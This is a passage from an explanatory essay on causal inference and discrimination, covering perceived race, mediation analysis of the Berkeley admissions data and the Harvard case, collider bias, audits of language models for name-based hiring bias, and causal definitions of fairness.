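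Marcellesi also describes an experiment that might do it. Thirty days after conception, scientists randomly assign embryos' biological traits by genetic engineering, and their social surroundings by swapping the embryos between mothers. Marcellesi concedes that this would not change anyone's race if race depends on one's biological parents. This is a large concession, because *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) finds that nearly all conceptions of race base membership on real or presumed descent. The experiment also changes the graph, because scientists who assign an embryo a new mother also assign it a new neighbourhood. If the mothers lived where each group's families live now, the experiment would find an effect of 11 points in the example above, instead of 5.

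Pearl (2018) replies more generally, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it. The paper answers two epidemiologists, Hernán and Taubman, who argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because losing weight through diet may have different consequences from losing it through exercise. For Pearl, do(x) refers to the smallest change that sets X to x and leaves everything else intact, except what responds to X. Tyre pressure can't change unless the tyre's volume, temperature or amount of air changes too, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the smoothness of a ride.

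This refutes the slogan as a general rule. It helps less with race, because the smallest change that sets X to x is clear only once someone has decided what X consists of. Pearl grants that obesity is a list of bodily factors and assumes that the analyst can write the list down, but people disagree about what the list for race should contain.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, avoid the problem by imagining an intervention on something other than race. They show when the adjusted difference between races can be read as the inequality that would remain if socioeconomic conditions early in life had the same distribution in each group. In the neighbourhood example, if half of each group lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, the rates would be 40% and 35%, so 5 points of the gap would remain and 6 would disappear. The numbers are the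 same as before, but this interpretation relies on the effect of neighbourhood on the rating, so the graph must contain no hidden common cause of the two. It no longer matters whether group membership affects neighbourhood or shares a cause with it.

VanderWeele and Robinson explain in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that this reading needs no hypothetical change to race itself, and that the meaning of the result depends on whether the analyst adjusts for conditions early or late in life. This reading does not explain why the remaining 5 points exist. The two also discuss a stronger interpretation, which treats the result as a real effect of race, meaning the joint effect of skin colour, the parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that all four be manipulable, at least in principle, and that the analyst has controlled for everything that confounds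 their joint effect.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Many researchers who accept Holland's slogan study perceived race instead, a shift that Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. The employer or official then receives the treatment, which is the belief that an applicant or defendant belongs to a certain group. An experimenter can change that belief without changing anyone's race. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner adds that treatment naturally occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic.

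*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after reading a police report. In the ideal experiment, someone would randomly change the word "white" to "Black" in some reports and compare charging rates. Without an experiment, the analyst compares reports that match in every relevant respect except the stated race. The analyst can adjust for everything else in the report, including an arrest that may itself have been discriminatory, because it all came before the prosecutor perceived the person's race.

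In the graph, perceived group is a new variable R between group and decision (X → R → Y). Suppose the officials in the neighbourhood example always judge a defendant's group correctly, and their files contain nothing else that differs between the groups. If only family history links group and neighbourhood, the back-door path from R to the rating is R ← X ← U → Z → Y. If group membership affects where people live, the path is R ← X → W → Y. Conditioning on neighbourhood blocks the path in both cases. Neighbourhood also meets the other condition of the back-door criterion, because an official's belief can't change where a defendant lives. The effect of perceived group is 5 points in both graphs, so the analyst needn't settle whether neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator for group itself.

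The question is now narrower. The effect of R is close to what the *Carson* court asked about, but the study no longer covers how the file came to look as it does.

Marcellesi has three objections to replacing race with perceived race. The first is that it is ad hoc, since researchers don't replace work experience with perceived work experience. They could do so without much loss, however, because an employer can only respond to what the employer perceives. The second, more serious objection is that a gap in health or education builds up over years through the decisions of thousands of people, so it isn't clear whose perception is the treatment. The third is that if race isn't a cause, an official's perception of race must be caused by something correlated with it, such as skin colour. Marcellesi argues that the official is then discriminating by colour and not by race.

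### Race as a bundle

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a composite whose parts may include skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, and they study these parts one at a time. An experimenter can't assign race as a whole but can vary one part, for example by changing the name on an application. A researcher can also compare members of the same group who differ in one part, such as lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

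Several nodes, each with its own arrows to the outcome and its own back-door paths, then replace the single node X, and no single number is the effect of race. In the neighbourhood example, a defendant's stated group changes the chance of a high-risk rating by 5 points, and the neighbourhood changes it by 30. If neighbourhood is one of the sticks in the bundle, the 30-point effect is also an effect of a part of race, even though it applies to members of group 0 who live in the same neighbourhood. Each of these effects is well defined. Whether any of them amounts to racial discrimination depends on how the stick relates to the rest of the bundle, which an experiment on one stick can't show.

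### The objection that mediators are part of race

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the graphs themselves. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they point out that Pearl's method assumes modularity, which means that one arrow in a graph can change while the others stay as they are. Modularity only makes sense if the variables are separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex are not separate from many of their supposed effects.

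Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. Attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule and don't cause it. If a graph drew these practices and beliefs as effects of "Catholic", modularity would allow every Catholic to switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its effects on everything else. A single Catholic can skip Mass or doubt the Pope, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that one person's change leaves the meaning of the category untouched, and that causal graphs are meant to describe general relations between categories.

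They apply the argument to Berkeley. The graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as though sex were a bodily trait that happens to influence which subject people choose. On their view, the social expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. Comparing men and women within the mathematics department therefore doesn't remove the influence of department from the effect of sex, because a woman in that department is still defying an expectation about women. Kohler-Hausmann had drawn the general conclusion in 2019 that "race cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment in the counterfactual causal model" (quoted by Leavitt).

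The same objection applies to perceived race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names common among Black Americans also led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record. A researcher who holds those beliefs constant has to decide whether they are part of perceiving race. If they are, holding them constant removes part of the treatment. A researcher who does so anyway, because only some reactions to race seem discriminatory, is relying on a moral view that the study should state.

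The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes an example of Hu's in which an employer turns down Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. To decide whether race made the difference, an analyst has to find his white counterpart, Greg. Greg might have a 3.7 at the same school. He might have a 3.9 there, if the analyst corrects for the gap between Black and white pupils at that school. Or he might have a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, if the analyst corrects for the national gap. The choice matters in practice because the employer might call back one Greg and reject another.

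One of two recent replies, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), accepts that social facts constitute race but separates those facts by time. The positions that people of a race hold now may be part of what their race is, while the positions they hold later are effects of it. A person's neighbourhood could then be part of their race, but an interview invitation next month would be an effect. This makes graphs usable again for analysing a single decision. It helps less with mediators such as department or neighbourhood, which were in place before the decision and are the ones in dispute.

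Leavitt questions both sides' premise that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. His unit is a decision-maker who reads a file, and y(x, v) is the decision for a file with race x and other features v. He defines a race effect as any contrast y(1, v) − y(0, v′), where v and v′ may differ. The average contrast is the all-else-equal effect if both races get the same distribution of features, and what he calls the within-race effect if each race gets the features typical of it. Both are causal effects on the decision-maker, and a single randomised experiment can recover either.

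In the neighbourhood example, the all-else-equal effect is 5 points. For the within-race effect, an official would receive files in which 60% of group 1 addresses and 40% of group 0 addresses are in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. This gives 43% against 32%, a difference of 11 points. The choice of effect can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found a preference for a Hispanic candidate among Hispanic voters when measuring the within-race effect, but none when measuring the all-else-equal effect.

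This answers the claim that causal inference can't represent race as a social category. But as a measure of discrimination, the within-race effect can fail to distinguish officials who respond only to neighbourhood from officials who respond only to group. If officials ignored group entirely, so that the 5 points fell to zero, the effect would still be 6 points because they would still respond to neighbourhood. It would also be 6 points if they ignored neighbourhood and penalised group 1 by 6 points. An analyst needs the all-else-equal effect to answer the *Carson* question, and the within-race effect to measure how a decision-maker treats the people who actually belong to each group.

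### Changing names in front of a language model

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, and these models are convenient subjects for experiments on perceived race. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a first and last name common among Black Americans and the other had a name common among white Americans. They gave each of 14 models one profile at a time and prompted it for a yes or no on whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

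The researchers chose the names, so nothing else about a candidate influenced which name they were given. The graph therefore has no arrow into the name and no back-door path, so the difference in the share of yes answers is the effect of the name. A positive gap in the table means that white-sounding names received a larger share of yes answers.

| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
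| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, and its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal by later training the models to behave well, but they did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

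An experiment on a model can also get closer to a counterfactual about an individual case than an experiment on an employer can, because a model, unlike an employer, can read the same résumé afresh under another name. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for the two names in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 of these only the white-sounding name got an interview, and in 443 only the Black-sounding name did. The difference of 510, divided by the total number of pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although the average gap was only 3 points. Race did not necessarily cause all of these differences, since swapping one white-sounding name for another might also change some answers.

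Other audits have produced different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped roughly as much as, or more than, any demographic difference. When the same application appeared under four names, the models nearly always identified it as a test. Gao and colleagues showed one profile at a time, which gave their models less evidence of being tested.

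Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names also suggest social class, and that their design can't separate class from race. In the graph, the name has one path to the decision through perceived race and another through perceived class. The audit measures the sum of the effects along both paths. Whether that sum is an effect of perceived race depends on what perceiving someone's race includes, which is the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised.

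Both audits also give every group the same qualifications. A model that shows no gap in such a test could still advance far fewer Black applicants from a real pool if it favors schools or employers that Black applicants have had less access to. To measure this difference, an auditor would have to draw each group's profiles from the qualifications its members actually have, as in Leavitt's within-race effect.

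## What happens when an analyst controls for department, occupation or criminal record?

In real applicant pools, unlike in audits with matched profiles, groups often differ in the departments they apply to, the jobs they hold or their criminal records. Analysts commonly control for such a difference by comparing people who match on that characteristic. The best-known example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where comparing applicants to the same department removed an apparent bias against women.

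### The Berkeley data

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined applications to Berkeley for autumn 1973, after allegations of bias. Across 101 departments, Berkeley admitted 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. Departments made most of the decisions, so if they had favoured men, some should have stood out when examined separately. Sixteen departments had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men.

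The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were hard to enter. Women were almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and departments that required more mathematics tended to admit a larger share of their applicants. To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there and added up the results. If departments had ignored sex, they would have admitted about 1,433 women, but they admitted 1,493. The calculation covered 96 departments, since the other five had only one applicant each.

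Later discussions mostly use the six largest departments, which had 4,526 applicants, about a third of the total. The counts below come from the University of Toronto's *STA429/1007 F 2004 Handout 3* (2004).

| Department | Men admitted, of those who applied | Women admitted, of those who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
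| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

The gap for these six departments combined is 14 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the whole campus. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

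### Why department changes the question

Like the drug trial described earlier, this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within subgroups. Sex was a confounder in the drug trial, so adjusting for it gave the drug's total effect. At Berkeley, department is a mediator, because an applicant's sex can influence which department they apply to, and the department affects their chance of admission (X → W → Y). Department therefore fails the first condition of the back-door criterion. If nothing confounds sex and admission, the total effect of sex in the six departments is the raw gap of 14 points, and adjusting for department removes whatever part of that effect runs through the choice of department.

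Comparing men and women within departments therefore addresses a different, narrower question than the total effect does, namely whether committees treated men and women who applied to the same department alike. A rejected applicant who accuses a committee of bias needs that answer, but someone who wants to know why so few women were entering Berkeley's graduate programmes needs the total effect.

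Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees were fair on the whole, but that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. They could not tell from their data how much the university had contributed to this. If some departments had discouraged women from applying, or the university had funded fewer places in the fields that women preferred, the university would have helped cause the gap even if the committees were perfectly fair.

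### Controlled and natural effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the parts of a total effect precisely. Y(x, w) is a person's outcome if X is set to x and the mediators to w, and W(x) is the value the person's mediators would take if X were set to x. In the Berkeley case, x1 is being a man, x0 is being a woman, and E is the average over all applicants.

**Controlled direct effect:** CDE(w) = E[Y(x1, w)] − E[Y(x0, w)]

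**Natural direct effect:** NDE = E[Y(x1, W(x0))] − E[Y(x0, W(x0))]

**Natural indirect effect:** NIE = E[Y(x0, W(x1))] − E[Y(x0, W(x0))]

The controlled direct effect compares admission rates when committees treat all applicants as men and when they treat them all as women, with everyone applying to the same department w. It has a separate value for each department. For the natural direct effect, each applicant applies where they would have as a woman, and only the committee's treatment changes. For the natural indirect effect, committees treat everyone as a woman, but applicants apply where they would have as men. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no choice of department can remove a committee's direct response to sex.

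Of these, the natural direct effect is closest to the question in *Carson*, if "everything else" means the qualifications the person would have had anyway. The controlled direct effect is more useful for a policy that would fix the mediator, such as hiring only people with a certain degree.

An experimenter who could set both sex and department could measure the controlled effect. Measuring the natural effects also requires knowing where the same person would have applied as a member of the other sex, which no experiment on separate groups can reveal. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed this out in 1992. According to Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years. The 2001 paper revived them by showing that assumptions in a causal graph can supply the missing information.

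### The mediation formulas

Under the standard fairness model, in which Z contains the confounders and no hidden variable affects both W and Y, all three effects can be calculated from ordinary data:

CDE(w) = Σz [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)] P(z)

NDE = Σz Σw [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)] P(w | x0, z) P(z)

NIE = Σz Σw P(y | x0, z, w) [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] P(z)

The first formula compares the two groups among people with the same confounder and mediator values, then averages over the confounders in the whole population. The second makes the same comparisons but weights them by how common each mediator value is in group 0. The third keeps group 0's outcome rates and replaces its mix of mediator values with group 1's.

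The difficult term in the natural direct effect is E[Y(x1, W(x0))], because it combines an outcome under one value of X with mediators under the other. The derivation groups people by their confounders z and the value w of W(x0). If Y(x1, w) is independent of W(x0) among people with the same z, the mediators someone would have had under x0 give no further information about that outcome, so the average outcome in each group is P(y | x1, z, w). Among people with the same z, the share in each group is P(w | x0, z). A hidden common cause of W and Y usually breaks this independence, and the formula then fails.

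Plečko and Bareinboim's Berkeley model has no confounders. Half of the women and 70% of the men choose sciences, and committees admit 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, regardless of sex.

NDE = 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0

NIE = 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.14

The entire 14-point gap is indirect. At the hypothetical second university, which favours men directly, the natural direct effect is 14 points and the indirect effect is zero. An analyst who also has data on departments can tell the two universities apart if the graph is right.

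### The formulas on the real data

If we assume for now that there are no confounders or hidden causes, we can calculate the natural effects of being a man from the data for the six real departments. Committees admitted 30.35% of the women. If the women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the men's rates, the figure would have been 30.25%, so the natural direct effect is −0.1 points. If they had kept their own admission rates in each department but applied where the men did, it would have been 51.6%, so the natural indirect effect is 21.3 points.

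These two effects add up to about 21 points, although the total effect is 14. Department A is the main reason. It admitted women at a rate 20 points above men's, but only 6% of the women applied there, compared with 31% of the men. Women's advantage in department A therefore counts for much more when the departments are weighted by the men's choices than by the women's. If the men had been admitted at the women's rates in the departments they chose, their admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.6%.

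The direct effect therefore favours women by 0.1 percentage points with the women's mix of departments and by 7.1 points with the men's. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* uses the mix among all applicants and gets admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. All three results are correct averages of the same six comparisons, and a study that reports only one should explain its choice of weights.

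The exact relationship between the effects uses a change in each direction:

TE(x0 → x1) = NDE(x0 → x1) − NIE(x1 → x0)

If the men had applied to departments in the same proportions as the women but kept their own admission rate in each department, their overall admission rate would have fallen by 14.3 points. The total effect (TE) is therefore −0.1 + 14.3, or 14.2 points.

A natural direct effect can be near zero even if some committees weren't neutral, as Bhadane and colleagues point out. In these data, the women's advantage in department A offsets lower rates for women in departments C and E. Bickel and colleagues illustrated the same weakness in their own pooled measure with an imaginary university where a department of "machismatics" admits 50 too few women and a department of "social warfare" admits 50 too many, so the campus total shows no bias. The controlled effects, one for each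 department, would reveal both biases.

The formulas also treat each applicant's outcome as independent of where other people apply, so the 51.6% figure does not forecast what would happen if women started applying where men did. Department A had limited places and could hardly have kept admitting 82% of women if several times as many had applied.

### How much does occupation explain?

Studies of pay and promotion often report how much of a gap "occupation explains". That share can depend on which natural effect the analyst calculates. In an invented firm, 20% of women and 60% of men work in technical jobs, and the rest work in clerical jobs. The firm promotes 20% of women and 40% of men in technical jobs, and 10% of each sex in clerical jobs. Overall, it promotes 12% of women and 28% of men, a gap of 16 percentage points.

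If the firm promoted women at the men's rate for each job but left them in their current jobs, it would promote 16% of them, so the natural direct effect is 4 points. If women had the men's mix of jobs but the firm kept promoting them at the women's current rate for each job, it would also promote 16%, so the natural indirect effect is 4 points. The remaining 8 points would disappear only if both changes happened together, because equal treatment in technical jobs helps only the women who have those jobs.

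An analyst could attribute either 4 or 12 of the 16 points to occupation. Differences in jobs would produce a 4-point gap if men and women were treated the same, while giving both groups the women's mix of jobs would reduce the gap by 12 points. Pearl describes the smaller figure as the part of the effect for which mediation is sufficient and the larger as the part for which it is necessary. The two are equal when the direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator, as in a linear model without interactions.

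The distinction matters to a policymaker with a limited budget. Pearl gives the example of choosing between making hiring blind to gender and removing gender inequality in education. In the invented firm, either reform alone would close a quarter of the gap, and both together would close all of it.

### When controlling creates a gap

So far we have assumed that no hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. The statistician William Kruskal challenged the Berkeley study on this point soon after it appeared. Bhadane and colleagues recount his example, in which an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. Comparing men and women within departments can then give the wrong answer.

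A small invented model shows how this happens. X is group membership, W is having a degree, Y is being hired, and U is a hidden advantage such as a wealthy family. X and U are independent fair coins.

- W = 1 with probability 0.1 if X and U are both 0, 0.5 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0.9 if both are
- Y = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.4U

Neither group membership nor the degree affects hiring. The employer hires 40% of each group, so the raw gap is zero. But an analyst who controls for the degree finds a gap both among applicants who have it and among those who don't.

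| | Share with U = 1 | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, group 1 | 64% | 45.7% |
| Degree, group 0 | 83% | 53.3% |
| No degree, group 1 | 17% | 26.7% |
| No degree, group 0 | 36% | 34.3% |

Among both graduates and non-graduates, members of group 1 appear to be 7.6 points less likely to be hired than members of group 0. This is because the degree is a collider on the path X → W ← U → Y. In group 0, half of the people with the hidden advantage get a degree, but only a tenth of those without it do, so five in six of the group's graduates have the advantage. Members of group 1 get degrees more easily, so a smaller share of their graduates have the advantage. The two groups' graduates therefore differ in family background on average. So do people without degrees, since members of group 1 who failed to get one are especially likely to lack the advantage.

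An analyst who applied the mediation formulas without knowing about U would get a natural direct effect of −7.6 points and a natural indirect effect of +7.6 points, although both true effects are zero. The data would look the same if U did not exist and the employer rewarded degrees but penalised group 1, so no test on X, W and Y could detect the mistake.

The error can also hide real discrimination, as it did for the employer described earlier who penalised one group at the interview. In this model, an employer who added 7.6 points to the chance of everyone in group 1 would appear fair at each level of W.

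Kruskal's objection is troubling for the Berkeley analysis because women in 1973 may have had to be unusually well prepared before they applied to a mathematical department. If so, a fair committee would have admitted them at a higher rate than men, and equal rates would indicate a penalty against women. Bickel and colleagues ruled this out by explicitly assuming that men and women applying in the same discipline are equally qualified, but they also acknowledged that men and women had not been equally prepared for every field.

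Measuring the hidden variable and adjusting for it solves the problem. *The Effects of Interventions* works through a similar hiring example in which family income affects both qualifications and hiring. The analyst compares men and women who have the same qualifications and the same income, then averages over the incomes in the population. In the model above, the gap is exactly zero among people with the same W and the same U.

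Assigning X at random would not solve this problem, because randomisation breaks the links between X and its causes but not the link between W and U. Pearl notes that Reuben Baron and David Kenny's influential 1986 guide to mediation analysis didn't mention common causes of the mediator and the outcome, and that most researchers in psychology and the social sciences then ignored them.

### What the Berkeley data can show if there is a hidden cause

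Bhadane and colleagues asked what remains testable if an unrecorded variable may affect both department and admission. Suppose sex has no direct effect. Each applicant would then get one fixed answer from a given department, whether treated as a man or as a woman. The people the department would admit and the people it would reject can't add up to more than everyone. This gives a condition that the data must satisfy for each department w:

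max over x of P(W = w, Y = 1 | x) + max over x of P(W = w, Y = 0 | x) ≤ 1

The first term is the share of all male applicants, or of all female applicants, who applied to the department and were admitted, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the two shares who applied to the department and were rejected. If the sum exceeds 1, sex must have a direct effect on admission. The largest sum in the six Berkeley departments is 0.32, for department C. Bhadane and colleagues found it almost certain that the data satisfy the condition that no sum exceeds 1, and concluded that the data can't show whether admissions were fair.

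The test could hardly have ended differently. Only 31% of the men and 6% of the women applied to department A, so even if it had admitted all of those men and rejected all of those women, its sum would have been only 0.37. Bhadane and colleagues also give the range of controlled direct effects compatible with the data, which for department A runs from −80 to +84 percentage points. The range is this wide because nobody knows how the department would have treated the many people who applied elsewhere.

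These limits allow for any hidden cause, however strong. Only a very strange hidden cause could make a department that rejects every woman fair. In the invented hiring model, U raises the chances of having a degree and of being hired by 40 points each, but distorts the comparison by only 7.6 points. Kruskal's objection shows that equal departmental rates don't prove fairness, but it doesn't show that a large hidden penalty is likely. Judging how likely one is requires evidence about how applicants to each department differed.

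### Controls that the decision-maker has shaped

Another dispute concerns mediators that may result from the alleged discrimination. Lawyers and economists call such a variable a tainted control. If an employer refuses to promote women to senior posts but pays everyone in the same post equally, an analyst who controls for rank will find no pay gap between men and women, even though the refusal to promote women caused one.

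The expert witnesses disagreed on this question in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a lawsuit accusing Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. The personal rating was meant to capture traits such as kindness and courage, and staff based it on essays, recommendations and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

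Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke University who testified for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. He argued that applicants' race influenced the rating, so controlling for it would hide part of the penalty. David Card, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified for Harvard, included the rating. He argued that it reflected qualities of the applicants that no other variable in the data captured, and that a model without it would attribute the effects of those qualities to race.

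Card and Arcidiacono both left out Harvard's overall rating because staff could take race into account when assigning it, but they disagreed about whether the personal rating had the same defect. Card controlled for parents' occupations, which Arcidiacono considered too inconsistently recorded. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favoured applicants from his main sample, while Card kept them because they competed for the same places.

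A simplified example with invented figures shows why admissions data alone could not settle the argument over the personal rating. Suppose staff give a high rating to 30% of white applicants and 20% of Asian American applicants, and the college admits 30% of people with a high rating and 5% of the rest. It then admits 12.5% of white applicants and 10% of Asian American applicants. This gap of 2.5 percentage points disappears when an analyst controls for the rating. The whole gap is discrimination by the college if staff gave lower ratings to equally strong files, but none of it need be if the files differed.

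Race X and the applicant's real personal qualities U may both affect the rating W. Controlling for W blocks X → W → Y, the path by which biased scoring would affect the final decision Y. If staff also respond to U directly when they make that decision, controlling for W also opens the collider path X → W ← U → Y. Leaving W out avoids both problems, but if U differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to Harvard, the estimated effect of race on the decision includes that difference. Neither model isolates Harvard's own treatment of race unless the analyst can rule out one of these arrows or measure U.

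The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, considered results with and without the personal rating. Card's approach showed no statistically significant penalty when the rating was included and a small one when it was left out. Burroughs thought recommendations from teachers and counsellors might account for part of the difference in ratings, and ruled for Harvard in 2019. Arcidiacono and two co-authors later reported that adding the rating to their own model reduced the estimated penalty by less than half, so the experts' other choices also affected the estimate. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, but it did not decide which statistical model was right.

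Testing how staff assign the rating would give more direct evidence. For example, new readers could score the same files with and without information about race. If the scores did not change, the teachers' recommendations might still be biased. If they were, the personal rating would be tainted for a study of how race affects a student's prospects, but not for a study of whether Harvard's staff discriminated.

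A criminal record raises the same issue, since police help to create it and other officials then use it. In an invented population, 40% of each group has committed an offence. Police catch half of the offenders in group 1 and a quarter of those in group 0, so 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have a record. If a risk score depends only on the record, group 1 will get worse scores on average. Controlling for the record removes that gap, which correctly shows that the score doesn't use race directly but misses the effect of unequal policing.

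The record is also a collider between group and past conduct. Among people without a record, a quarter of group 1 has offended, compared with a third of group 0, because police missed more of group 0's offenders. Suppose an official learns about past conduct from an interview and rates 50% of offenders and 10% of other people as high-risk, regardless of group. Among people without a record, the official will rate 20% of group 1 and 23% of group 0 as high-risk. An analyst who controls for the record would conclude that the official favours group 1. If the two rates were equal, the official would have to be treating group 1 more harshly than group 0 for the same past conduct.

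## How have these rules been turned into definitions of fairness?

An analyst who decides whether to control for a criminal record is also deciding whether to accept it as a route by which race may affect a decision. Since 2017, computer scientists have proposed definitions of fairness that require the analyst to state this choice. Each definition divides the causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome into allowed paths, which the analyst, the law or a policy treats as legitimate, and the rest. Some definitions need only a causal graph, some concern the effect of an intervention, and some concern what would have happened to a particular person.

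### Unresolved and proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if X influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction Ŷ shows unresolved discrimination if the graph has a directed path from X to Ŷ that passes through no resolving variable. At Berkeley, if department is resolving, only a direct arrow from sex to admission counts as unresolved discrimination. If no variable is resolving, every causal path counts, and the criterion becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity. This counterpart is weaker than demographic parity because a spurious gap doesn't violate it.

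An analyst can check for unresolved discrimination using only the causal graph, without estimating any effects. But an analyst who draws the arrow X → Ŷ as a precaution will find unresolved discrimination even if the effect along that arrow is zero.

Proxy discrimination starts from the opposite presumption. Every influence of X is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name. If V is the proxy, a predictor is free of proxy discrimination when

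P(ŷ | do(V = v)) = P(ŷ | do(V = v′)) for all values v and v′

This is a question about intervention, the second of Pearl's three levels. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies to avoid the problem of manipulating race itself.

Suppose past interviewers took 3 points off the rating W of every applicant with a foreign-sounding name (V = 1), and a model ranks applicants by W. Hiding the names from the model doesn't help, because the ratings already contain the deduction. The model has to use the name and rank applicants by W + 3V, which cancels the deduction. Hiding the names would be enough only if they had no effect on the model's other inputs.

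The corrected model may still disadvantage an ethnic group, for example through schooling. The meaning of "proxy discrimination" is also unsettled. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that none is clearly right.

### Interventional fairness

An average over a whole institution can hide opposite biases. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a college where department A admits only qualified men and department B only qualified women. If half of each sex is qualified and applicants choose departments at random, the college admits a quarter of each sex. Intervening on sex does not change the overall admission rate, although within each department it determines whether a qualified applicant is admitted.

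Their definition therefore fixes other variables as well. A predictor is K-fair, for a set of variables K, if for every value k

P(ŷ | do(x1), do(k)) = P(ŷ | do(x0), do(k))

Interventional fairness requires K-fairness for every possible set K. Salimi and colleagues consider this too strict in practice, so they let the user list admissible variables, through which X is allowed to influence the outcome. Justifiable fairness requires K-fairness only for sets that include all the admissible variables. Both are second-level definitions.

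Assigning applicants to a department is different from comparing applicants who chose the same one. In another of their examples, both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. Women split evenly between the departments, but the qualified ones mostly choose A. Few men choose A, and all who do are qualified. Department A therefore admits 80% of its women and 100% of its men, and department B admits 20% and 44%, so both seem to favour men. But if everyone had to apply to A, it would admit half of each sex, so the college is justifiably fair. Comparing applicants within departments makes the departments look biased because it conditions on department, which is a collider between sex and qualifications.

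A predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path from X to it passes through an admissible variable. A company can guarantee this by training a model on admissible variables alone, without knowing the rest of the graph, though the model may be less accurate. Salimi and colleagues instead add and delete training records until the outcome is independent of the inadmissible variables given the admissible ones. On a standard dataset of incomes, one version of this method removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%.

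None of this protects individuals. The coin-toss admissions described earlier pass, because the admission rate is 50% whichever sex an experimenter assigns.

### Counterfactual fairness

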